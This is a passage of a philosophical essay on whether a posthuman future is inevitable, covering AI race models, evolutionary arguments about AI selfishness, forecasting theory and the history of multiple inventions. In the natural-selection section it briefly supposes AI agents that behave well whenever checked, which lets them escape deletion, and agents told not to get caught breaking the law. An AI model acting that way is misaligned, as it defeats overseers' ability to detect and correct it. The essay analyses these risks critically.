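At p = 12% and q = 14%, each side wants to match the other, because building alone is worse than a mutual halt (−3.2 against 0) and being the only one without the machine is worse than a race (−20.8 against −14). A race and a mutual halt are therefore both stable. A side does better to build if it thinks its rival is more than 32% likely to be building, so two governments that would both rather wait could still race because they suspect each other.

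At p = 15% and q = 25%, holding back is better whatever the rival does, because even if the rival is building, a second project would add too much danger to be worthwhile.

The prize is the same in every row, and only the risks differ. More generally, building is worthwhile against a rival that isn't building only if p is below 1/11 (about 9%), and against a rival that is building only if q is below 10% + 0.9p. If p is low and q is high, say 5% and 20%, each side wants to build only if the other doesn't.

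The two sides may also disagree about the risks. If one believes the figures in the top row and the other believes those in the bottom row, the optimist builds the machine even though the pessimist holds back. Persuading one government that the machine is dangerous therefore won't prevent it from being built, but persuading every government that could build it might.

What verification must achieve depends on the risks. If they are 12% and 14%, inspections only need to bring each side's suspicion below 32%. If they are 2% and 5%, a side would build even if it knew its rival was idle, so an agreement also needs a response to cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a secret project with probability d, early enough for the other side to start building and cancel the advantage. A cheat's expected payoff is then 7.8 − 12.8d, which is negative once d exceeds about 61%. Whether inspectors could detect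 secret AI projects that reliably is an open question, although the history of arms control offers some guidance.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which every team builds AI and chooses only how careful to be. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. More teams and more enmity can raise the risk of disaster, especially when skimping on safety affects who wins more than capability does.

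More surprisingly, information can also raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability, and averages 67% if both teams know both. A team that knows it is slightly behind can cut safety by just enough to overtake, and the leader has to cut its own safety to prevent that.

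This need not undermine the case for inspections, which would provide different information. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable their rivals are, whereas inspectors would check whether a rival was building at all. An inspection that revealed both might do some harm as well as good. The model also can't show that a race is unavoidable, because no team in it can decline to build.

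### Natural selection among machines

In Dafoe's account, competition selects among groups of people. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will also select among AI agents. His premises are that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones, because the selfish agents will outcompete them. He thinks we can predict this without knowing how the agents will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity.

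*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others.

AI agents could easily meet all three conditions. Hendrycks imagines companies adapting agents to different tasks and giving them different limits. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. "Selfish" here describes an AI's effects and doesn't require a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder for humans to understand,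 since this reduces human control. Such a broad definition makes selfishness much easier to find, but it also makes each instance less alarming.

A trait can spread through most of a population even if its advantage is small. If one agent in a thousand is careless about the law, and careless agents spread 5% faster per generation than careful ones, the careless agents become the majority after about 142 generations. That would take humans thousands of years, but Hendrycks thinks multiple AI generations could pass in minutes.

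Now suppose developers find and delete a share k of the careless agents in each generation. The ratio of careless to careful agents then changes by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − k) per generation, so it shrinks if k is above 4.8%. Modest human control over copying can therefore reverse the outcome, even though all three of Lewontin's conditions still hold.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this kind of control. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution is less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people choose traits such as docility and obedience. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still grants that natural selection is a proven way of producing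 selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works just as well in software as in living things.

An article on Human Progress points out that dogs have evolved under artificial selection for millennia, yet most breeds are friendly because breeders removed the aggressive animals. It identifies control over reproduction as the mark of domestication. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to copy, change and delete.

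Domestication could fail in several ways. Some breeders want aggression, which is how pit bulls came about, and a company might similarly want an agent that is ruthless toward its competitors. Developers may also be unable to tell which agents are careless. If an agent behaves well whenever anyone checks, k is zero for it, and the checks help it spread by removing less cunning rivals. Finally, people may stop controlling the copying. In Hendrycks's story, AI systems eventually run the projects that develop new AI systems, and the original designers' intentions soon stop mattering.

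This last failure matters most for the question of inevitability. While people control the copying, selection favours whatever they select for, good or bad. If they give up control, Hendrycks's prediction of selfish agents becomes much more plausible, and the change would be hard to reverse. But his argument about selfishness can't show that people are bound to give up control. For that step he relies on competition between companies and countries, and in the game above, the result of competition can depend on what the rivals believe. Hendrycks himself proposes countermeasures, including limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation, which would make little sense if he thought the outcome was fixed.

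The argument also applies better to some routes than to others. Vinge noted that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with a core "based on fang and talon". If he is right, an enhanced human could start out more dangerous than a machine, because selection has already shaped the human.

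### The second law of thermodynamics

Some accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, appeal to physics. *Notes on e/acc Principles and Tenets* (2022), by the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and a co-author who goes by bayeslord, argues that thermodynamics favours larger and more intelligent civilizations because they are better at finding and using free energy (energy that can do work). Verdon and bayeslord have no particular loyalty to biological life, so in their view machines could carry on the process without us.

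Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, which is roughly a measure of how far its energy has spread out, doesn't decrease. The Earth is not isolated, because it receives concentrated energy from the Sun and radiates it away as heat. This flow allows order to build up locally, as in a growing tree. But the law doesn't require that order, and it also holds on Venus and Mars, which have no civilizations. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use around 20 terawatts of power. The sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on solar panels or bare rock, so the second law holds equally on a planet covered in data centres and one covered in lichen.

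Verdon and bayeslord draw on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, whose *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013) connects thermodynamics with living things. England shows that if something copies itself at a rate g and falls apart at a rate δ, each act of copying must produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ), in units of Boltzmann's constant. This result gives the minimum entropy a fast replicator would have to produce, but it doesn't show that one will appear or that it will replace slower ones.

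A stronger claim is that systems driven by a flow of energy tend to produce entropy as fast as they can. Some physicists have proposed versions of this, but the hypothesis is disputed and doesn't follow from the second law. Even if true, it would give no date for a posthuman future and no reason to expect intelligent machines in particular, since forest fires also turn free energy into heat quickly. A nuclear war would too, and it could end civilization rather than help it grow.

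A more modest version is that groups that capture more energy tend to outgrow those that capture less. This has often been true, but in that case rivalry drives the growth. The argument then becomes Dafoe's, with energy as the contested resource, and like his it depends on a rival staying outside any agreement to stop.

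## Arguments that future knowledge cannot be foretold

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Arguments from the very long run and from competition both assume that people will learn to build things they can't build now. The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody can predict what people will learn. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was historicism, by which he meant the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. His argument runs:

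1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

*Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that Popper thought his earlier work had shown only that historicism was a poor method, but that this argument refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

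The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper defends it by arguing that if we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. No predictor, whether a scientist or a computer, can predict its own future results. A teacher can predict what a pupil will know next year only because the teacher already knows it, and nobody already knows what humanity has yet to discover.

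The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires already having the concept.

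He also gave a reason for unpredictability that doesn't depend on inventions. Someone still deciding between two courses of action can't predict which they will take, although an observer might. A government deciding whether to allow superintelligence is in the same position, so its ministers can't settle the question by forecasting their own decision.

### Foreseeing a capability without its design

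Even if Popper's premises are true, his conclusion follows only for the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. A demographer can estimate fairly well how many 60-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because nearly all of them are 40 now and living there. But the arrival of superintelligence depends on new knowledge about as much as anything could, so Popper's conclusion would apply to it.

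A better reply is that MacIntyre's story depends on how detailed the prediction is. If the Stone Age forecaster had predicted only that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones, he would have been right without any idea of a wheel. Predictions of superintelligence are usually this general. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and he left open how it would work. Fisher and Severini note that in 1983 Vinge was surer that the singularity would come than of how it would happen. He wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important".

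Being able to describe a capability doesn't mean that anyone will achieve it. An engine that runs forever without fuel is easy to describe, but nobody will ever build one. A forecaster needs some further reason to think that someone will achieve the capability, and sometimes a known method provides one. For example, someone who sets a computer to work out more digits of pi can say roughly when it will finish, though not what the digits will be, because mathematicians already have a method that is sure to work. Forecasters disagree about whether AI researchers have a method that leads to superintelligence.

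Not knowing the design can also make it very hard to give a date. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about how much computing the brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power. Others conjectured that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave the machines ten orders of magnitude short. If hardware doubled in power every two years, engineers would close a gap of three orders of magnitude in about 20 years and ten in about 66. Vinge thought that with the larger gap, hardware progress might stall first because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work, and then the singularity might never come.

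A forecaster can also extrapolate a trend without knowing what will sustain it, as when someone expects faster computers next year without knowing how engineers will build them. Popper answered that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and that a trend centuries old can change within a decade. Fisher and Severini illustrate the danger of extrapolating with the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or before. He could not tell from the coal figures how long the doubling would last. Extrapolation is therefore most useful over short periods, when the conditions behind a trend are likely to hold.

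Physical limits allow more reliable predictions because they hold whatever posthuman minds are like. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so posthumans living there would have to wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth. But such limits can only show that some futures are impossible. Proving from physics that a posthuman future is inevitable would require ruling out every alternative, and no known law excludes extinction, a technological plateau, or a decision not to create posthumans.

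Popper also allowed for predictions about what will happen if certain conditions hold. Mises Wire mentions a defence of Marx along these lines, that he was describing tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. The same defence works for Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which is conditional on research continuing. Anyone who calls a posthuman future inevitable can't use this defence, because their prediction has to hold whatever people do.

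### The sceptic's ignorance

Popper's argument counts against people who doubt that superintelligence will come as much as against people who expect it, though the doubters sometimes welcome it. "Nobody will ever build a superintelligence" is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge. To be certain of it, a sceptic would need to know that no researcher will ever find any method that works, including methods nobody has thought of yet. MacIntyre's story also applies to sceptics. Someone who says that AI lacks a crucial insight can't describe that insight fully without having it, and so can't easily judge how far away it is.

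Even if future knowledge cannot be foretold, a proof of impossibility would let us rule out a posthuman future, just as physics lets us rule out an engine that needs no fuel. Vinge mentions two well-known attempts at such an argument, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. Searle questions whether a computer running a program could understand anything, but he allowed that it might behave exactly as if it did. So even if he is right, a machine could outperform us at almost all intellectual work. Penrose argues that human mathematical insight goes beyond what any computation can do. That would limit computers, but some other device or an enhanced human might still surpass us.

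The symmetry applies to certainty and doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely. Most imagined inventions don't arrive in any particular year, so someone who knows nothing else about an invention should not give it a 50% chance of arriving next year. "It won't come by next Christmas" is usually a safer prediction than "it will never come". In posts collected from an email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge ranked a very abrupt singularity as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity second, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. This ranking is odd given his earlier claim that if the singularity can happen, it will, unless he thought that people might be incapable of building it.

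### When a forecast changes its own truth

A published forecast is new knowledge that people may act on. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. If a forecaster announces that the price of wheat will be high, farmers may plant more, which lowers the price.

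The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose p is the probability that a forecaster announces, and f(p) is the real probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. The public forecast is correct if

f(p) = p.

A solution, known as a fixed point, must exist if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announced probability never makes the real probability jump. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1. The graph of f therefore starts on or above the diagonal, where the announced and real probabilities are equal, and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

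Suppose a warning about a dangerous machine prompts people to prevent it, and

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

If the forecaster keeps quiet or announces 0%, the chance is 90%. If she announces 90%, people take enough precautions to bring it down to 36%, and she looks like an alarmist although her warning reduced the danger. Her announced probability p is correct if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625, or 56.25%. But if she cares more about safety than accuracy, she should announce 100%, which brings the chance down to 30%.

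Now suppose instead that belief draws in effort. When people expect the machine to arrive, investors fund it and engineers move into the field, so that

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p²(3 − 2p).

This has three solutions, at about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854.

| Announced chance | Real chance if warnings prompt prevention | Real chance if belief draws in effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 14.6% | 81.2% | 14.6% |
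| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 56.25% | 56.25% | 57.5% |
| 85.4% | 38.8% | 85.4% |
| 100% | 30% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, a sceptic who announces 14.6% is correct if people believe him, and so is an enthusiast who announces 85.4%. The technology, the laboratories and the laws are the same in both cases, and only the public's expectations differ. The forecast of 50% is correct too, but it is unstable. If the forecaster announces 55%, the real chance is 56%, and if she keeps revising her forecast to match, it rises to 85.4%. If she starts from 45%, it falls to 14.6%.

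An inevitable event has to stay close to certain whatever people believe about it, so the graph of f would have to be a nearly flat line close to 1. A confident forecast can be well calibrated even if the event isn't inevitable, and nobody can tell from the forecast alone whether it would have held up if people had believed something else.

The real f for superintelligence probably mixes both effects, since the same announcement can alarm a government and excite an investor, whatever its author intended. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates competitive pressure to develop it first, which is the second pattern. They also report that in 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the risk of extinction, signed by prominent AI researchers. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General had cited it in proposing steps toward global governance of AI, which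 looks more like the first pattern.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models a similar contrast with two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. He finds that in a group of only trackers, a public forecast can be correct if everyone believes the forecaster, even when no correct private forecast is possible, so the main obstacle is credibility.

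Credibility also matters when warnings prompt prevention. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know how far people will believe her. If the public reacts only half as strongly in the first example, f(p) becomes 0.9 − 0.3p and the correct announcement rises from 56% to 69%. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone knowing enough about the public's reaction to find it.

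Sometimes no forecast can remain accurate once it is announced. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening unless the forecast reaches 50%, at which point parliament passes a ban that cuts the chance to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any other is too high. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found more generally that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

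Perdomo deals with the jump by letting the forecaster randomize. In the parliament example, she could toss a coin to choose between announcing 49.9% and 50%. Over many cases, the event would happen about half the time, in line with her average forecast. But each announcement would be badly wrong, since the real chance would be either 90% or 10%. Perdomo proves that forecasts made this way can pass very demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also needs repeated rounds of forecasts and outcomes to learn how people react, but the arrival of the first superintelligence can happen only once.

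Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster can improve her score by making the outcome more predictable as well as by being right about it. A common penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example where belief attracts effort, the correct forecast of 14.6% has an expected penalty of 0.125. Announcing 3% discourages some of the effort and lowers the real chance to about 10%, so the forecaster understates the chance but has a lower expected penalty of 0.097.

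### The wall across the future

Some writers place the limit of prediction at the arrival of superintelligence. Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science-fiction writers had been among the first to notice this, because they "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once set posthuman stories millions of years ahead. By 1993, he thought, even a story about an interplanetary empire was set beyond what they could foresee.

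In the 1998 discussion, Vinge accepted a more modest summary of his view. It said that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which leaves room for some understanding. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson also doubted that faster thinking must mean much faster progress, since progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and computers had become much faster over the previous century without speeding it up much.

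Another participant, Mike Lorrey, suggested that the wall was really a horizon, which recedes as people approach it because they become more intelligent too. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it that way. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person makes the whole journey. He pointed out that an embryo becomes a child, but it would be strange to describe the child as an embryo who had seen further.

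People often say that we could no more understand posthumans than insects understand us. The programmer Hal Finney replied that insects predict us quite well in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly that flies away from large animals will often escape a person with a net, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us without knowing anything about our thoughts. Finney concluded that we might foresee some simple facts about posthumans without coming close to understanding them. He is right that understanding isn't all or nothing, but insects owe their success to many generations of natural selection, in which those with bad instincts died. The dodo, which had no fear of people, went extinct before it could adapt to them.

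The philosopher David Roden (2012) argues that nobody can specify in advance how posthumans would differ from us. He thinks they would be individuals descended from us, through biology, culture or technology, who had at some point become disconnected from us. The difference would depend on that history, not on the presence or absence of some human essence. On his view, the only way to evaluate the posthuman condition is to witness posthumans emerge. Since our own technical activity might produce them, we have an interest in understanding them, and he infers that we therefore have an interest in making or becoming them.

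His inference is doubtful. Climate scientists have an interest in understanding nuclear winter, but that gives nobody an interest in starting one. Learning by witnessing makes sense when a mistake is small or reversible, but creating a posthuman more capable than everyone else might be a large and irreversible mistake. Roden's claim about ignorance is also stronger for some things than for others. We can already say what a life expectancy above 500 years would mean, and we could recognize it from mortality figures. It is much harder to judge now whether such a life would be worth living.

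Someone can consistently be sure that superintelligence will arrive while knowing nothing about what comes after, just as a person holding a sealed letter can be sure of opening it tonight without knowing what it contains. But Vinge is certain mainly because he expects rivals to compete for the advantages of superhuman machines, and those advantages would come only after superintelligence arrives. If nobody can know what happens then, nobody can know that the machine will help whoever builds it. Vinge can answer that rivals only need to believe it will. The arrival then depends on a belief that could change, and a government that accepted that the aftermath is unknowable would have less reason to race toward superintelligence.

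Someone who accepts that the singularity is certain can be sure, at most, that the first superhuman mind will exist. Whether most people would then upload themselves, merge with machines, die out or carry on much as before would depend on later events, and Vinge himself says our models no longer work once such a mind exists. He admitted in 1998 that he had no business speculating about the world after the singularity. His prediction that the human era will end shortly afterwards is speculation of the same kind.

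## Evidence from the history of invention

### A tree that nobody designed

Popper denied that anyone can find laws of history and use them to predict its course. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, claim something close to such a law. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever people now choose. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and bans to barriers that delay the water but don't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

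The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or make electric light before they learned to generate electricity. These dependencies form a tree. Barnett and colleagues say that people discover this tree rather than design it, because the dependencies come from how nature works.

It is hard to deny that inventions have prerequisites, but this only rules out some orders of events. The argument for a fixed future also requires inventions to follow soon after their prerequisites. Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1300, yet the telescope, which is two lenses and a tube, didn't appear until 1608. Telescopes need better lenses than spectacles do, which may explain part of the delay. As evidence that inventions do follow soon after their prerequisites, Barnett and colleagues cite inventions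 that several people made at about the same time, and similarities between societies that had no contact.

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues add that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years after enough computing power for it became available.

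Some of these inventors were less independent than others. Whittle had applied for a patent seven years before either engine ran, and people still argue about whether Bell's side learned what was in Gray's notice. Even if every pair was fully independent, the pairs would show only that the invention did not need one particular person. If Hall had died in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult, but a ban that both countries enforced would have stopped both men.

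### How scholars counted multiples

Sociologists use the term "multiple" for a discovery that two or more people make independently. William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas published the best-known list of multiples in 1922. It has 148 entries, from calculus to the typewriter, which they collected from histories of science and of practical inventions. Nearly all the entries date from the last few centuries. Ogburn and Thomas wanted to show that multiples were common, so they did not try to count discoveries that only one person had made. They thought such a count would mean little, because nobody has a reason to invent something again once it is widely known.

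Deciding which discoveries were "the same" took judgement. Ogburn and Thomas left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino and Harvey had contributed such different things. Yet they kept the principle of hydrostatics, which they credited to Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later. Their entry for aluminium includes Hall, Héroult and the Cowles brothers, although the brothers' furnace worked differently from the other two men's. They credited printing to both Gutenberg and Coster, although most historians now treat Coster's claim as a legend.

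Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is also on the list, alongside that of the three botanists usually said to have rediscovered it in 1900. Brannigan argues in *The Reification of Mendel* that Mendel was concerned with how new species arise through hybridization, and that later scientists reinterpreted his experiments in light of their own disputes. If so, the coincidence is partly a result of how later scientists read him. INSEAD Knowledge points out that even modern pairs of papers reporting the same discovery vary in how similar they are.

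*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert K. Merton's view that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once need special explanation. A good example for Merton was the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that others later made again. This is close to deleting a discovery from history to see if it returns. But it can't show that every lost discovery returns, because an unpublished discovery that nobody repeated would leave no trace if the notebook was lost too.

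Merton was more careful about inevitability than people who quote him tend to be. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery but seldom know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of researchers far enough, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

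### What chance alone would produce

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed that if discovery is largely luck, we should expect many discoveries to be made independently by more than one person. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get several, and some get none. The chance that a particular apple gets none is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%.

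More generally, suppose that independent searchers find each possible discovery μ times on average. The share of discoveries that they find exactly k times follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

If μ = 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, exactly one person makes each of another 37%, and two or more people make each of the remaining 26%. A historian would see only the discoveries that somebody made, and about 42% of those would be multiples. Searchers would have missed more than a third of the possible discoveries, yet the share of multiples would look like strong evidence that discoveries were bound to happen.

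The psychologist Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in the lists that Merton and Ogburn and Thomas collected. The lists don't include missed discoveries, but the model can be used to estimate their share. It predicts that the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3, where μ is the mean number of discoverers per discovery, so if μ = 1 there should be three pairs for every triple. Simonton also thinks the lists leave out many multiples, mostly those with few discoverers. If they leave out more pairs than triples, the true μ is lower than the one estimated from the lists, and searchers missed more discoveries. If μ were 0.8, they would have missed 45%. He concludes that scientific and technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate", and that luck matters so much that the theory of great geniuses does no better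 than social determinism.

A determinist can reply that people search more than once. The next thousand pickers can reach for the apples still on the tree, and if each round is like the first, only 13.5% remain after two rounds and 0.7% after five. Price's model would then support the determinist, because most discoveries missed in one round would be made in a later one.

The reply is right if later searchers are as likely to find the remaining discoveries as earlier searchers were to find theirs. They may be less likely to, because the discoveries people miss tend to be hard or unattractive. Suppose half of all possible discoveries are easy, with an average of 1.9 finders per round, and half are hard, with an average of 0.1. The overall average is still 1, but missed discoveries stay unfound much longer than they would if every discovery had that average.

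| Rounds of search | Still missing if all are equally easy | Still missing if half are hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 53% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 30% |
| 10 | practically none | 18% |
| 20 | practically none | 7% |

There is some evidence that discoveries do differ this much. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work in place of the old. They found a long tail of discoveries with many independent finders, which doesn't fit a simple Poisson model. They regard their results as support for Merton, and a discovery with a dozen finders indeed did not depend on any one of them. But when searchers crowd around some discoveries, fewer people are left to look for the others. The test is also loose, because two papers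 can displace the same older paper without containing the same idea.

Counting multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) can't show how many discoveries people miss. In the 1980s, simulations of the discovery process gave the same distribution of multiples under several different assumptions, for instance about whether researchers heard of one another's successes and failures, but the number of discoveries nobody made varied with the assumptions.

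The odds of reaching a large goal such as superintelligence also depend on how the discoveries combine. If each has a 63% chance per round, as in Price's model, and the goal requires ten of them, the chance of getting all ten in one round is 1%. If any one of the ten would be enough, the chance is 99.995%. Vinge assumed that one would be enough when he counted the many routes to superhuman intelligence. The tree that Barnett and colleagues describe looks more like the case where all ten are required, at least along any one branch.

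### How often researchers duplicate each other

Lists of multiples can't show how common multiples are, because their compilers went looking for them. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* notes that nobody seems to have compiled a list of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in one database, often before publication, and between 1999 and 2017 about 2.9% of proteins there involved independent discovery. For American patents the figure was about 0.02%, judging by formal disputes over who had invented something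 first.

Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 54–67%. He stresses that this estimate treats all ideas alike. Ideas that look important in advance attract far more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance were 10%, the chance that nobody published within twenty years would be only 12%.

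He concludes that the trunk of human knowledge is fairly secure, but the position of its branches and twigs is not. The fragile discoveries are those whose importance people see only afterwards. This supports the expectation of superintelligence, since few goals are more obviously important. But the steps toward it may be less obviously important. If the only workable method depends on an idea that now looks like a curiosity, few people will be working on that idea, however many are working on AI.

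Obvious importance also makes a discovery robust only because it attracts researchers, and Merton's warning applies to them. Having many researchers protects a discovery against the random loss of one, but not against a policy aimed at all of them. Suppose ten independent teams, each equally likely to succeed, together have a 10% chance of making a discovery each year. If governments closed nine of the teams, the chance that nobody made the discovery in twenty years would rise from 12% to 81%.

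### Aztecs, wheels and lost machines

Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry, so they were hardly independent in the way two civilizations can be. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a society that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated and terraced fields, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency, monumental stone buildings, a monarch with a hereditary nobility, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that a society's problems often have only one efficient solution.

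This is the best evidence in the essay, but the sample is smaller than it looks. The Spanish did not invent zero, for example, which came to Europe from India through the Arab world. Ideas spread within each hemisphere, so the comparison is really between two hemispheres rather than two peoples who each invented everything on the list independently. The list of similarities also leaves out differences, such as the iron, gunpowder and ocean-going ships that Cortés had and the Aztecs lacked.

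The similar inventions also came at very different times. People in Mesopotamia were writing before 3000 BC, more than two thousand years before people in Mesoamerica. The order differed too, although order is one of the things Barnett and colleagues say would stay roughly the same. Mesopotamians worked copper before they had cities, whereas the builders of Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, built one of the largest cities in the ancient world without metal tools.

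In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, collects further counterexamples. One is that the Aztecs knew of wheels and put them on toys but never used carts. The archaeology broadly supports him. Wheeled figurines survive from Mexico, though most come from the Gulf coast and predate the Aztec empire, and they may have had a ritual use. The usual explanation for the lack of carts is that Mesoamericans had no large animals to pull them. They also had porters and, in the Valley of Mexico, canoes, which move heavy goods easily.

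Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow or pull a handcart themselves. He has some support from Europe, where people had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in the Middle Ages. His other example, that the Incas loaded llamas but never harnessed them to carts, is weaker. There is no sign that the Incas knew of the wheel, and many of their roads had stairs, where a cart is little use.

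He also cites a Greek geared calculator from the second century BC and says that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. He must mean the Antikythera mechanism, which divers recovered from a shipwreck in 1901 and which tracked the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. He is right that there was a long gap, but simpler geared calendars survive from the Byzantine and Islamic worlds, so the craft declined without dying out. Evidently, one workshop had what it needed to build such a machine, but that was not enough for such machines to spread.

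Roman concrete is a weaker example. Drago calls it the most resilient concrete ever made and says it was lost for nearly two thousand years. Large-scale use did collapse after the fall of the western empire, but the Roman architect Vitruvius described mortar made with volcanic ash in a book that survived, and the engineer John Smeaton used Italian ash in the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s. Researchers have only recently worked out why some Roman concrete lasts so well. The claim that it is the most resilient ever made also rests on the structures still standing, since nobody can inspect the ones that collapsed.

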